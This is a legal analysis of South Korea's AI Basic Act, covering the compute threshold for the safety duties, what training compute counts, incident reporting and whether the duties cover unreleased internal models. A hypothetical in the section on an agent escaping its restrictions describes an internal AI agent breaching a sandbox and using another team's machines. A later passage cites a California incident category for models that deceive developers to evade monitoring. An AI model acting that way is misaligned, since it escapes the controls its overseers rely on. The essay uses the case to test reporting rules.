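The transparency duties in Article 31 barely apply to purely internal agents. Operators must notify users in advance, and Eichen reads the ministry's rules as placing both the notice and labelling duties only on the use operator that supplies the user. BSA (2025), a software trade association, had welcomed a similar rule in the draft guideline because it spared developers whose models other businesses turn into products.

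Shin & Kim report that an operator using AI solely for its internal business purposes is also expressly exempt from all or part of the notice and labelling duties. They list this exception alongside Article 23 of the Enforcement Decree, which is binding, so a company can rely on it more safely than on a guideline. The exception is most useful to a company that is already an operator because of another product.

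The ministry could use the exception to argue that the high-impact duties cover internal use, but I don't think this argument should succeed. The exception would be unnecessary if internal use always fell outside Article 31, and Shin & Kim list no equivalent exception for high-impact AI. However, Articles 33 to 35 apply when an operator provides something, and drafters often add exceptions merely to remove doubt.

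If that is right, a company that uses a high-impact agent only internally has none of the high-impact duties. It does not have to check whether the agent is high-impact, arrange human oversight, publish the overseer's name and contact details, keep supporting records for five years or try to carry out an impact assessment. The ministry's impact assessment guideline also ties the assessment to providing a product or service.

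These gaps are substantial for an agent that screens job applicants with no human involvement, since the ministry lists fully automated hiring as a high-impact use. The Act also gives companies a small incentive to build their riskiest internal tools themselves, because only a purchased agent comes from a supplier with duties under the Act.

The safety duties in Article 32 also apply only to operators, but the article does not mention users or open with "when providing". A company that is already an operator therefore cannot assume that it is exempt from those duties for the same reasons.

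## The training-compute threshold and the two conditions beside it

Article 32 puts safety duties on AI business operators only for AI systems that reach a certain scale, which the Act leaves to the Enforcement Decree. Article 24(1) of the Decree sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute;
- state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a level of risk that could broadly and seriously affect human life, physical safety or basic rights.

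Park and BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission to the ministry, both describe the conditions this way. The International Trade Administration writes that systems may face the duties if they meet criteria "such as" these, which could suggest that meeting one is enough. Later in the same submission, BSA writes that any AI trained above 10^26 FLOP "will be considered in-scope". If that were right, the conditions on technology and risk would have no effect, so BSA's first description is the one to follow.

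The Act gives some support to the looser version. In Park's translation, Article 32(1) covers systems whose training compute reaches "the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree" and contains no other test. Someone could therefore argue that the government had the power to choose a number but not to add conditions. But operators have no reason to challenge the extra conditions, which narrow their duties, and the ministry is unlikely to enforce a wider rule than the one it wrote.

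Article 24(1) does not limit the duties to general-purpose models. Park contrasts this with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which covers only such models. The Korean duties could therefore, in principle, apply to a very large model trained only to design proteins or control robots.

### A total, not a speed

The threshold is an amount of computation, but people often misread it as a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described the equivalent American threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) correctly describes it as the amount of computation used in training. The mistake is easy to make because engineers write "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second.

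Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they do 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach a total of 10^26 after about 290 days. On the mistaken reading that the threshold is 10^26 operations per second, the company would need 250 billion such chips to reach it, and the Act's safety duties would apply to nobody.

Although the Act follows the EU's law in many other ways, it uses the American compute threshold. Clark lists the threshold as 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, and 10^25 in the EU. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Korean Decree has no equivalent, so a biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have been at ten times the American threshold but reaches only a hundredth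 of the Korean one. This could matter for unreleased models, since a drug company may well train a biology model purely for its own research.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of the compute used to train a language model is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

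Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (500 × 10^9) × (33.3 × 10^12) operations, or about 10^26. The exact product is 9.99 × 10^25, just below the threshold, but the formula is too rough to determine whether such a model would reach it.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, not the total. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, or about 2.7% of the threshold, even if the model's total number of parameters is many times larger.

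The ministry does not rely on this formula alone. According to Baker Botts, the draft safety guidelines of September 2025 offered three approaches: theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs. The calculation with 10,000 chips above is a simple version of the third. *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a summary of the same package by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, adds that the draft covered when to assess the total and what to include in it. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* reports that the final guidelines also deal with how to determine whether a system is covered.

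A company that keeps good logs can measure its own training compute fairly accurately. An outsider usually has to estimate it from parameter and token counts, which the developer of an unreleased model has no need to publish.

### Korean and foreign models

Park, writing in spring 2026, found that no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Published figures for two of the largest Korean models from early 2026 are consistent with this. SK Telecom reports that A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, about 33 billion of them active, and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. LG AI Research reports that K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on 11 trillion tokens.

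| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example above | 500 billion | 33.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | about all of it |
| Second example above | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | about 1/37 |
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | about 1/50 |
| K-EXAONE | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | about 1/66 |

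These estimates leave out later stages of training, but those would have to be enormous to change the result. Even counting all 519 billion parameters of A.X K1, instead of only the active ones as is correct, gives a total of just 3.1 × 10^25 operations. A successor trained on the same amount of text would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters to reach the threshold. A Korean company could in theory have an undisclosed model that reaches it, but training that model would have taken roughly fifty times the computation used for A.X K1.

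It is less clear whether any foreign model meets the standard. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, did, although the government expected some to appear. But Park cites training-compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI of 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, both of which were already public by then. The government may have thought that these models failed one of the other two conditions, or it may not have trusted outside estimates. Park calls such projections speculative.

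### What goes into the total

To measure training compute, Article 3(2) of the ministry's draft Notice of August 2026, as quoted by BSA, counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Pre-processing means preparing the training data, for instance by filtering out poor text, and fine-tuning means further training for a particular purpose. A company may leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution" to actually improving the AI's capabilities. The draft does not define a substantial contribution, and BSA asked the ministry to do so.

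The rule therefore counts compute broadly and then lets the company subtract some of it. The company presumably makes the first decision about what to subtract, since it holds the records, and when it is near the threshold it has an obvious reason to decide in its own favor.

#### Abandoned runs

If a company starts a training run, dislikes the result and deletes the model, it can probably exclude that computation from the next model's total, because the computation contributed nothing directly to that model. It can probably also exclude computation lost when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved copy. But the computation that produced the saved copy contributed to the model and should count.

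Experiments are harder to classify. Before a large run, researchers often train many small models to find out which settings work best. The small models do not become part of the large one, but the lessons may improve it a good deal. The phrase "training-related" is broad enough to include these experiments, and a company could not easily say that they contributed nothing. But Article 32(1) refers to the compute of a particular AI system, and if every useful experiment counted, a laboratory's whole research history might count toward the total for its latest model. Excluding the experiments seems the better reading, though the draft does not rule out including them.

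#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, receives scores for its answers and adjusts its parameters to score better. This is training that improves the model, so the compute it uses should count toward the threshold. It is easy to leave out by accident, because an estimate based on the original training text omits it.

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It then generates 120 trillion tokens of its own attempts at tasks and is trained on all of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, so this second stage adds 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.08 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold, although the first stage alone reached only about an eighth of it.

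A company that excluded the generation step would lower its total to 8.4 × 10^25, below the threshold. The exclusion would be hard to defend, even though the step resembles ordinary use of the model, because the model could not learn from attempts it never made. The company would have a better case for excluding attempts that it discarded without the model learning anything from them.

The total can also grow over time. If a company keeps training an in-house model on its engineers' work, the model might cross the threshold long after it first went into use, with no launch or other event to prompt a new calculation.

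#### An unreleased teacher model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate the answers of a larger one (the teacher). The developer may then sell the student and keep the teacher for itself.

Say the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and has one trillion active parameters. It writes five trillion tokens of training text, at a cost of about 10^25 operations. The student has 50 billion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, for another 6 × 10^24. There are three possible totals for the student:

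- 6 × 10^24, if only its own training counts;
- 1.6 × 10^25, if producing the teacher's text also counts;
- about 3.2 × 10^26, if the teacher's own training counts too.

Only the last figure is above the threshold. The draft's wording best supports the middle one. Generating training text prepares data, much as preprocessing does, and it clearly helps the student. The teacher's training also helps the student, and "any training-related computation" could be read to include it. But that computation trained a different system, which has its own total.

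Other ways of counting would include the teacher's training in the student's total. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which proposes controlling AI through compute, traces an output back through the computations that could have changed it. Those include the teacher's training, because a different teacher would have produced a different student. The Korean draft has no such rule, and applying one would be difficult when a developer trains its model on text from another company's AI.

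The teacher could still be covered even if its compute is left out of the student's total, because it exceeds the threshold on its own and selling the student makes its developer an AI business operator. Whether the operator then owes safety duties for the teacher depends on whether those duties cover models that an operator keeps in-house, not on how compute is counted.

#### Modified models and combined systems

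Under Article 3(1)2 of the draft, an operator takes on all the safety duties if it substantially modifies an AI and so brings it within Article 32. If a company downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The original training seems to count, unlike a teacher model's, because the company is continuing to train the same model. BSA objects that such a company would have to account for training it never saw, while the original developer would have no duties under Article 32.

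BSA also complains that neither the Act nor the draft makes clear whether the duties apply to AI models or AI systems. It wants them to apply to models, since a system may combine several models with other software. Article 32(1), in Park's translation, says "AI system". Read literally, this leaves unclear whether an internal agent built from two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, counts as having a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Adding the two figures seems wrong if one model only transcribes speech for the other, but more reasonable if the two plan and act together. BSA's preferred rule would avoid this problem, but it would ignore risks that appear only when a company combines models.

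### Arguments for and against the threshold

The main argument for a compute threshold is that nobody can fully list a new model's dangers in advance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that existing models have not shown. If more compute tends to produce more capable models, a compute threshold lets regulators pick out models that deserve attention before anyone has found a specific danger.

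The threshold is also practical because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and so know early on that it may owe safety duties. A capability test can't give a firm answer until there is a model to test, and its result depends on how hard the testers try. Using compute is therefore helpful for unreleased models, since outsiders have no chance to discover what those models can do. The threshold also saves almost every small company from having to check whether it is covered.

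Park thinks the number needs reconsidering. He points out that models now gain much of their ability from the compute they use while running, for example when they reason at length before answering, and that this matters as much as training compute. The threshold doesn't count compute used this way, so a company could run thousands of copies of a model day and night on its own research without adding to the model's total, unless it also trained the model on the results.

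A more basic problem is that training methods improve while the threshold stays the same. If developers learn to build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold will miss some systems that the safety duties were meant to cover. It may also include mediocre models, since inefficient training can push them past 10^26.

The threshold seems useful as a first filter but poor as a strict requirement. Because the Decree requires all three conditions, a model below 10^26 stays outside the safety duties however advanced or dangerous it is. The conditions on technology and risk can exclude a model that the threshold wrongly includes, but they cannot add one that it misses. Lowering the threshold to the European figure of 10^25 would help for a while, and the other two conditions could still exclude harmless models. According to BSA, the working group reviewing the Act for the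 ministry is expected to consider whether a compute threshold is still appropriate.

### State-of-the-art technology and internal operation

BSA's English submission describes the technology condition as requiring AI that is "constructed and operated" with the most advanced AI technology. Can a company meet this condition if it operates a model only for itself?

BSA's Korean version puts quotation marks around 최첨단 AI 기술 ("most advanced AI technology") and 구축·운영 ("construction" and "operation", joined by a dot), which suggests that BSA took these words from the Decree. In Park's shorter summary, the condition is only that the system "utilizes" state-of-the-art technology.

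The word 운영 means running or managing something and does not imply a customer. A company that runs a model on its own servers for its own researchers is operating it in the ordinary sense. The Act uses a different word, 제공, for providing something to others, and BSA's account of the condition does not include it. Purely internal operation can therefore meet the technology condition if the technology is advanced enough.

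The safety duties fall only on AI business operators, but that limit comes from the definition of an operator in Article 2(7). It is not a reason to read "operated" in the Decree as "operated as part of a business that supplies AI". That reading would change nothing for a company that has never provided AI, and it would give a company that sells one model and keeps another for itself an exemption that the wording does not contain.

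A model that its developer has finished but never put to use is a harder case. The dot in 구축·운영 usually joins related words and can mean either "and" or "or". BSA translates it as "and", which would require both construction and operation. A model sitting in storage is not operating, and a few tests after training may not amount to operation either. However, the phrase may only mean that the advanced technology is to be found in how the system is built and run, without making operation a separate requirement. Park's summary fits that reading better. The developer of a stored model has an argument for exemption, but that argument would fail once its staff began to use the model regularly.

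It is also unclear what "state of the art" means for models that nobody outside the developer has seen. If the comparison is with products on the market, a company's secret model could be well ahead of them, and it would be odd to exclude it for that reason. The standard also changes over time, so a model that was among the most advanced when it was trained may be ordinary two years later. It would then presumably drop out of Article 32, even though its training compute has not changed.

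### The risk of broad and serious effects

The developer of an unreleased model would most naturally base its defence on the risk condition, arguing that the model can harm few people because few people can use it. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a risk.

The ministry has changed its draft definition of risk. In the September 2025 draft of the Notice, as Bae, Kim & Lee summarise it, risk was the possibility that the "use" of an AI system might infringe basic rights or endanger public safety, limited to what was technically foreseeable. The August 2026 draft defines risk by the likelihood that someone's life, body or basic rights will be infringed and the severity of the potential harm. BSA's Korean version of this definition includes 인공지능 수명주기 전반에 걸쳐, "throughout the AI lifecycle", which its English version omits. A lifecycle normally includes development, so the newer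 definition makes it harder to argue that risk begins only once a model has customers. A definition in a Notice does not control the meaning of the Decree, but the ministry would probably read the two together.

"Basic rights" is also a broad term. BSA points out that the Constitution's list includes equality, privacy, free expression, the choice of occupation and property. A model can affect some of these without threatening lives, though the effects must still be both widespread and serious. In *A Legal Analysis of the Concept of Safety under Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Kim and Hong (2026) add that the Act uses the word "safety" in several provisions without defining it, which leaves the scope of the safety duties uncertain.

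Keeping a model in-house should therefore count as evidence of lower risk, but not as proof. A model that translates documents on a computer with no internet connection can hardly have broad effects, however much compute went into it. But an internal agent that is good at finding security flaws and has internet access could damage systems far outside the company. A thief could also copy a powerful model's weights and misuse them, so the developer's security matters too.

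This makes the risk condition somewhat circular in practice. A company cannot tell whether its model meets the condition without examining what the model can do and what might go wrong, yet Article 32 requires operators of covered systems to identify and assess risks, among other things.

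## What the safety duties require

Under Article 32, an operator whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the minister. In Park's translation, the article's last paragraph leaves the methods for carrying out these duties to the ministry.

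Park connects the article with the Bletchley and Seoul Declarations, which governments signed at the AI summits of 2023 and 2024. He also thinks the article was partly influenced by SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed. California later passed a successor, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026.

### The Guideline and the draft Notice

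The detail comes from two documents. One is the non-binding AI Safety Assurance Guideline of January 2026, which the ministry issued with the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. The other, a Notice on how to carry out the Article 32 duties, would be binding, but it was still a draft when BSA commented on it on 24 August 2026. It is unclear whether the ministry has finalised it since. BSA asked the ministry to wait until the working group reviewing the Act had finished.

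Without a final Notice, an operator of high-performance AI still has the three duties, because they come from the Act. But the ministry's detailed methods and deadlines are probably only advice. For example, the Act requires an operator to assess its risks, but the Guideline's schedule of quarterly reviews probably isn't binding.

Neither Digital Policy Alert nor Eichen mentions a special rule in the Guideline for research models or models used only in-house, though their summaries are short enough to have left one out. Bae, Kim & Lee's summary of the September 2025 drafts is slightly better evidence that there is no such rule, because it lists the transparency exemption for internal business use but no exemption under the safety guideline. Eichen and Digital Policy Alert also say that the work on risks covers the whole life cycle, which presumably includes the stages before release.

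### Finding and reducing risks

According to Eichen, the developer first looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and ways to misuse the system. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which people try to make the system behave badly. It then assesses how severe, likely and frequent the harm from each risk would be, and how important and manageable the risk is. The developer must document these assessments and update them every quarter.

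The assessors must come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. After the assessment, the company ranks the risks by severity and likelihood, chooses a remedy for each and gets the plan approved. Higher risks require stricter approval. The company then repeats the assessment to check that the remedies worked.

A company can do all of this for a model it never provides to others. It can red-team the model without having customers, and it can check its own logs to see how often its agents go wrong. The people who might misuse the model are employees and thieves rather than members of the public. Reducing the risks is easier, because the company can withdraw access or switch the model off without breaking a contract.

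The independence rule is harder for a small laboratory to meet, because it may have few people outside the development team. A company that wants to keep its model secret may also be reluctant to bring in outsiders. Quarterly updates suit an in-house model well, because it may have no launch date to prompt a review and may change a good deal in three months if the company keeps training it.

Park criticises the Guideline's obligations as broad and ambiguous, and wants the ministry to make them more predictable. The assessment factors partly support his complaint. Eichen lists five of them but gives no level of risk at which a company must stop using a model, so two companies could follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions.

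### Monitoring and responding to incidents

Eichen reports that the second duty requires the developer to decide what counts as a safety incident and watch continuously for incidents and early warning signs. A dedicated team handles the response. Like the risk assessors, it must be multidisciplinary and independent of the developer's business interests, and it must be able to call on outside experts. The developer also needs written procedures for every stage from noticing an incident to reviewing it, and must train everyone involved in the system's life cycle to follow them.

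None of this depends on releasing the model. A company can monitor an internal agent more closely than almost any other AI because it owns the computers, logs and accounts. By contrast, a developer that has published its model's weights cannot see what most people do with them.

The draft Notice adds a timetable for reporting incidents to the ministry:

- a report that an incident has occurred, within 24 hours of becoming aware of it;
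- a report on the initial response, within 7 days of the first report;
- a report on how the company handled the incident, within 15 days of the first report.

BSA's Korean version makes clear that the 7-day and 15-day deadlines both run from the first report. If a company learns of an incident on 1 March and reports it on 2 March, the second report is due by 9 March and the third by 17 March. The third must explain the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and the plan to prevent a recurrence.

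Eichen gives the same three periods when describing the January guidance. The September 2025 draft seems to have been less strict, since Baker Botts mentions only a seven-day deadline after serious incidents.

### Submitting the results

The third duty, submitting documentation to the ministry, is the one through which the state would learn that an unreleased model exists. Eichen reports that developers must document their risk management and incident response and submit this within three months of determining whether an AI meets the criteria. They must submit further documentation within one month if a modification increases the risk or they discover new risks. Baker Botts reports that the September 2025 draft also required annual submissions, but Eichen does not mention these.

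The three-month period starts when a company determines that its model qualifies, not when the model is launched, so a company could meet the deadline for an in-house model. If a company finishes training in March and determines on 1 April that the model qualifies, its documents are due by 1 July, even if the model is already in daily use and nobody plans to sell it.

The company itself decides when to make the determination, which is a weakness. When a company is preparing a launch, its lawyers and customers ask whether the product complies. If only its researchers use the model, the company could put off the determination for a year, and it is unclear when the three months would begin. A deadline that ran from the date the model crossed the compute threshold would be harder to avoid.

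The one-month rule could be demanding because internal models can change often. A company may retrain an internal model every week and give it new tools in between. If several of those changes increase the risk, the company could have to send the ministry supplementary documents repeatedly, whereas a commercial developer might make the same changes in one new version.

Article 32(2), in Park's translation, requires submission to the minister and does not mention publication. A company could therefore comply without announcing a secret model, although it would have to trust the ministry with a description of the model's dangers.

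### Who is bound after a substantial modification

Under the draft Notice, the duties fall on the developer of a high-performance AI and on any AI business operator whose substantial modification turns another AI into one. The draft does not define a substantial modification. According to Eichen, the January guidance gives these examples:

- retraining at least a third of the parameters (his text has "retaining", apparently a misprint);
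- fine-tuning that changes what the system covers or how risky it is;
- changing the architecture;
- combining the system with high-impact AI;
- changing where the system runs in a way that expands its use.

The last two involve little or no training, so they cannot push a model over the compute threshold. They could still bring a system into scope by making it meet the risk condition. Say a company buys a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only to translate documents on an isolated computer. If the company then connects the model to a power station's controls, its training compute stays the same, but an error could now affect thousands of people.

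The draft seems to leave a gap where the original model is already high-performance AI. A company that retrains half of such a model has modified it substantially, but the second limb does not apply because the modification didn't bring the model into scope. The ministry could answer that the company is a developer under the first limb, since the January guidance treats a modification that significantly affects performance as development. This seems right, but it makes the second limb less necessary than it looks.

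In either case the Notice can bind only AI business operators, so it would not apply to a company that has never provided AI to others.

BSA wants anyone who modifies a model to be responsible only for the risks their changes create, and it doesn't want the original developer to be automatically responsible for what others do to the model. This division is sensible when two companies are involved, but it serves no purpose when one company trains, modifies and runs its own model, because that company has all the information.

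### An agent that escapes its restrictions

Suppose a company's internal agent runs on an unreleased model that meets all three conditions, and that the company owes the duties for it. Researchers ask the agent to speed up an experiment inside a sealed-off computing environment. The agent finds a flaw in the barrier, gives itself access to another team's machines and runs the experiment there. An engineer notices the next morning and shuts it down. Nobody outside the company is affected.

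The agent's unauthorized use of the company's own machines probably isn't a reportable incident under the draft Notice. BSA's translation defines an incident as a case where, because of a malfunction or a similar cause, "a risk is actually realized" or serious harm to public safety arises. A risk concerns harm to a person's life, body or basic rights, and the agent has harmed none of these.

BSA reads the first kind of incident as requiring actual harm, which is the more sensible reading, though the Korean wording leaves some doubt. BSA's Korean version describes an incident where 위험이 현실적으로 발생, literally "a risk actually arises". Since the draft defines risk partly as the likelihood of harm, someone could argue that a risk arises as soon as a dangerous agent is loose. But a company would then have to report every serious danger it created in a test.

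The Guideline is less clear. Eichen lists "major system malfunctions or loss of control" among its examples of safety incidents, and the escape is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. But the examples illustrate a definition that requires a significant impact on life, safety, basic rights or public safety, so they cover a loss of control only if it has such an impact.

Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the agent copied employees' medical records to a place where other staff could read them, it would have infringed their privacy, which is a basic right, and the company should report the incident. If the agent got onto the internet and disabled a hospital's computers, the need to report would be obvious.

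The company might object that its agent did not malfunction, because it pursued its assigned task effectively. The Korean word translated as "malfunction", 장애, usually means a breakdown. But the phrase "or a similar cause" probably covers the barrier's failure, even if the agent itself did not malfunction.

The ministry should still learn about the harmless escape, but weeks later and as a risk rather than an incident. The escape reveals a new risk, so under the Guideline the company would have to repeat its assessment and send supplementary documents within one month.

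California's law deals with some escapes more directly. One of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, according to BSA's summary, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk, but nobody has to be hurt. The Korean draft has no equivalent. This is a significant omission for internal agents, because a harmless escape may be the best warning a company gets before a harmful one.

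### BSA's objections to the reporting rules

BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, accepts that only serious incidents should be reportable but thinks the draft does not specify which incidents are serious. It asks, for example, whether an infringement of a person's "body" requires physical injury. It fears that companies will report trivial errors to be safe, making the important reports hard to find. It wants the ministry to list specific harms, such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage.

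BSA also argues that a broad duty would encourage companies to assess fewer risks, so that fewer events count as risks that came true. This argument is weaker because the draft defines risk by the possible harm, not by what the company wrote in its assessment. Leaving a risk out of the assessment would not remove the duty to report it, but might make the company slower to notice it.

A list limited to physical and financial harm would make the rule clearer, but it would exclude both the leaked medical records and the harmless escape. BSA cites the Californian law as a model of specific drafting, but BSA's own list omits that law's category for deceptive models. The ministry could make the rule specific without adopting BSA's list.

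The 24-hour deadline is the other main complaint. BSA says it is unclear whether the clock starts when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has happened or confirms it, and asks for the last. It compares the draft with two foreign laws:

| Law | Usual deadline for the first report | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Korean draft Notice | 24 hours | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days for a possible death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
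| California | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

The European comparison is imperfect. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, while Park matches the Korean safety duties with the Act's rules on general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55. California's law is a closer comparison, and its 24-hour deadline applies only to emergencies.

BSA's case is stronger against the final deadline. A company can report within a day that something has gone wrong with an AI system, but finding the cause may well take longer than 15 days. BSA would replace the fixed period with "as soon as practicable", which a company could stretch for months. A fixed deadline with extensions for difficult investigations would be a better compromise. BSA also asks the government to let companies use their existing security procedures, such as those based on the international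 standard ISO/IEC 27035, to deal with remaining risks and prevent a recurrence.

Another of its objections is that the draft does not specify who must report when one company develops an AI and another runs it, and that a developer may not hear about an accident at a customer's site. This objection hardly applies to unreleased models, because the company that develops them also runs them.

It is unclear whether the ministry has replied to BSA's comments. When it launched the working group in March, five months before those comments, it acknowledged that some opinions it had received would need more consultation or changes to the Act and the Decree. Dropping incident reports altogether would set Korea apart from other governments. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) reported in November that New York had begun registering companies under its upcoming AI safety law and that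 Australia was pursuing legislation to require risk assessments and incident reports.

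## Whether the safety duties begin before release

A company can carry out most of the Article 32 duties for a model that it never releases, but it is harder to tell whether it has to. Articles 31, 33, 34 and 35 apply when an operator provides or intends to provide AI or a product built on it, whereas Article 32 does not mention providing anything.

### The wording of Articles 31 to 35

The difference is easiest to see in Park's literal translation:

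| Article | What the operator must do | Connection with providing AI | Must it act in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users about the AI | "intends to provide" a product or service | Yes |
| 31(2) | Mark generated output | "provides" generative AI or a product using it | Not stated |
| 32(1) | Ensure the safety of a system above the compute threshold | None | Not stated |
| 33(1) | Check whether the AI is high-impact | "When providing" | Yes |
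| 34(1) | Manage the risks of high-impact AI | "When providing" | Not stated |
| 35(1) | Try to assess the impact on basic rights | "When providing" | Yes |

The contrast exists in the original Korean as well as in the translation. The ministry's impact assessment guideline reprints Article 35 in Korean, where the phrase is 제공하는 경우, "in a case where [the operator] provides".

The National Assembly appears to have left "providing" out of Article 32 on purpose. If it had wanted the safety duties to depend on a product, it could have used the phrase that opens each of the next three articles.

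But the Act was not carefully drafted. Park points out that Articles 31(2) and 31(3) impose largely the same labelling duty, which he blames on a drafting error. He also writes that the ministry cared more about reconciling conflicting positions than about a complete and coherent text. Drafters who repeated a duty by accident could also have left out a phrase by accident, so the difference in wording is good but not conclusive evidence.

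A purely literal reading has another problem. Article 32 requires an operator to ensure the safety of "an AI system" above the threshold, but does not specify whose. Taken literally, a company that sells a small translation app would have to manage the risks of every high-performance system in the world, including its competitors'. The article must assume some connection between the operator and the system, and commentators supply different ones:

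- Future of Privacy Forum describes operators that "operate" systems above the threshold.
- Shin & Kim describe operators that provide high-performance AI.
- BSA, summarising the draft Notice, puts the duties on the developer and on anyone whose substantial modification brings a system into scope.
- Park describes operators "whose models" meet the threshold.

These are one-line summaries, and none of the four discusses a model that stays in-house. The ministry does not appear to have published an answer either. Park's account of how the Act passed, which cites committee minutes, mentions no debate about when the safety duties begin.

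The three readings below are therefore the author's own interpretations:

- Reading A: a company that is an operator because of any product owes the duties for every qualifying system it has developed, released or not.
- Reading B: a company is an operator only for the AI it provides, so the duties begin when it releases a system and then look back over the system's earlier life.
- Reading C: the duties begin during the development of a system meant for release, and a system never meant for release stays outside.

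### Reading A: every qualifying system the operator has developed

Reading A needs the fewest additions to the text. A company that sells a chatbot it has developed is an AI business operator, and it remains one while it develops another model. If the in-house model meets the three conditions, it is also a system of the kind Article 32 describes. Reading A then has to add only that the operator developed the system.

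Neither of the draft Notice's two categories, the developer and the substantial modifier, depends on a release. The January Guideline also suggests that the duties don't depend on one, because its three-month deadline for submitting documents runs from the company's decision that a system qualifies, not from a launch. But neither document can change the Act, because Article 32(3) lets the ministry set out only how operators carry out the duties and submit their results. The draft's title in BSA's Korean version, a Notice on methods of fulfilling the safety obligation, fits that limit. The documents are useful mainly as signs of how the ministry understands the article.

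Even under Reading A, the duties do not begin on the first day of training. Article 32 covers a system whose cumulative compute "is equal to or greater than" the threshold, so it does not cover a model that has not yet reached 10^26 operations. If a company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 120 days, the model crosses the threshold on day 40. The conditions on technology and risk might take longer to meet, especially if the technology condition requires the company to operate the model, not just train it. A sensible company would still start its risk assessment before the run, since it already knows that the planned total exceeds the threshold.

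The main objection to Reading A is that it makes the duties depend on something irrelevant. A company's translation app has no effect on how dangerous its in-house research model is, yet under Reading A, selling the app brings the research model under Article 32. This is a fair criticism of the Act but a weaker argument about what the Act means. Legislatures often attach duties to a type of business rather than to each of its activities, partly because types of business are easier to identify. A company that can afford 10^26 operations of training will also usually be selling some kind of AI, so the rule would exclude few of the developers it was meant for.

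It is less clear whether a company that is only a use operator owes the duties. Suppose a games company sells a chatbot built on another firm's model and also trains its own large model for internal use. Article 32 applies to an "AI business operator", which includes use operators, so the company seems to owe the duties. But according to Park's comparison table, the ministry's rules place them on development operators, and this company has not provided any AI that it developed. The draft Notice might still cover the company if "developer" has its ordinary meaning, but not if the Korean text uses the statutory term for a development operator.

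Under Reading A, a corporate group could also avoid the duties fairly easily. It could put its research laboratory in a separate corporation that keeps the model and sends the parent company only finished software and written findings. The laboratory would supply the results of using AI, not AI itself, so it would not become an operator, and the parent would have no qualifying system of its own.

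### Reading B: only the AI that the operator provides

Reading B starts from the fact that a company's role under the Act depends on the AI in question. Under the ministry's interpretation, a bank that buys hiring software is a user of that software. If the bank also builds a chatbot for its customers, it is an operator for the chatbot, but this does not make it an operator for the hiring software. "Operator" therefore seems to describe a company's relationship to a particular product, and a company has no such relationship to a model it does not provide to anyone.

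This is a good argument, and Shin & Kim's summary fits it. But if "operator" already meant "operator for the AI it provides", the words "when providing" in Articles 33 to 35 would add almost nothing. They make more sense if a company can be an operator in general but owes certain duties only when it provides certain things. Reading B therefore implies that the phrase is redundant in all three articles, which is possible, since the statute also contains the same labelling duty twice.

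Starting Article 32's safety duties only at release is harder to defend. Articles 31(1), 33(1) and 35(1) require the operator to act in advance, presumably before release, while Article 32 does not include the words "in advance". If its duties began only at release, a company would have to check whether its hiring software was high-impact before selling it, but could release a model trained with 10^26 operations and start assessing the risks afterwards. It would be strange for the duties concerning the most powerful systems to begin later than a routine check on hiring software.

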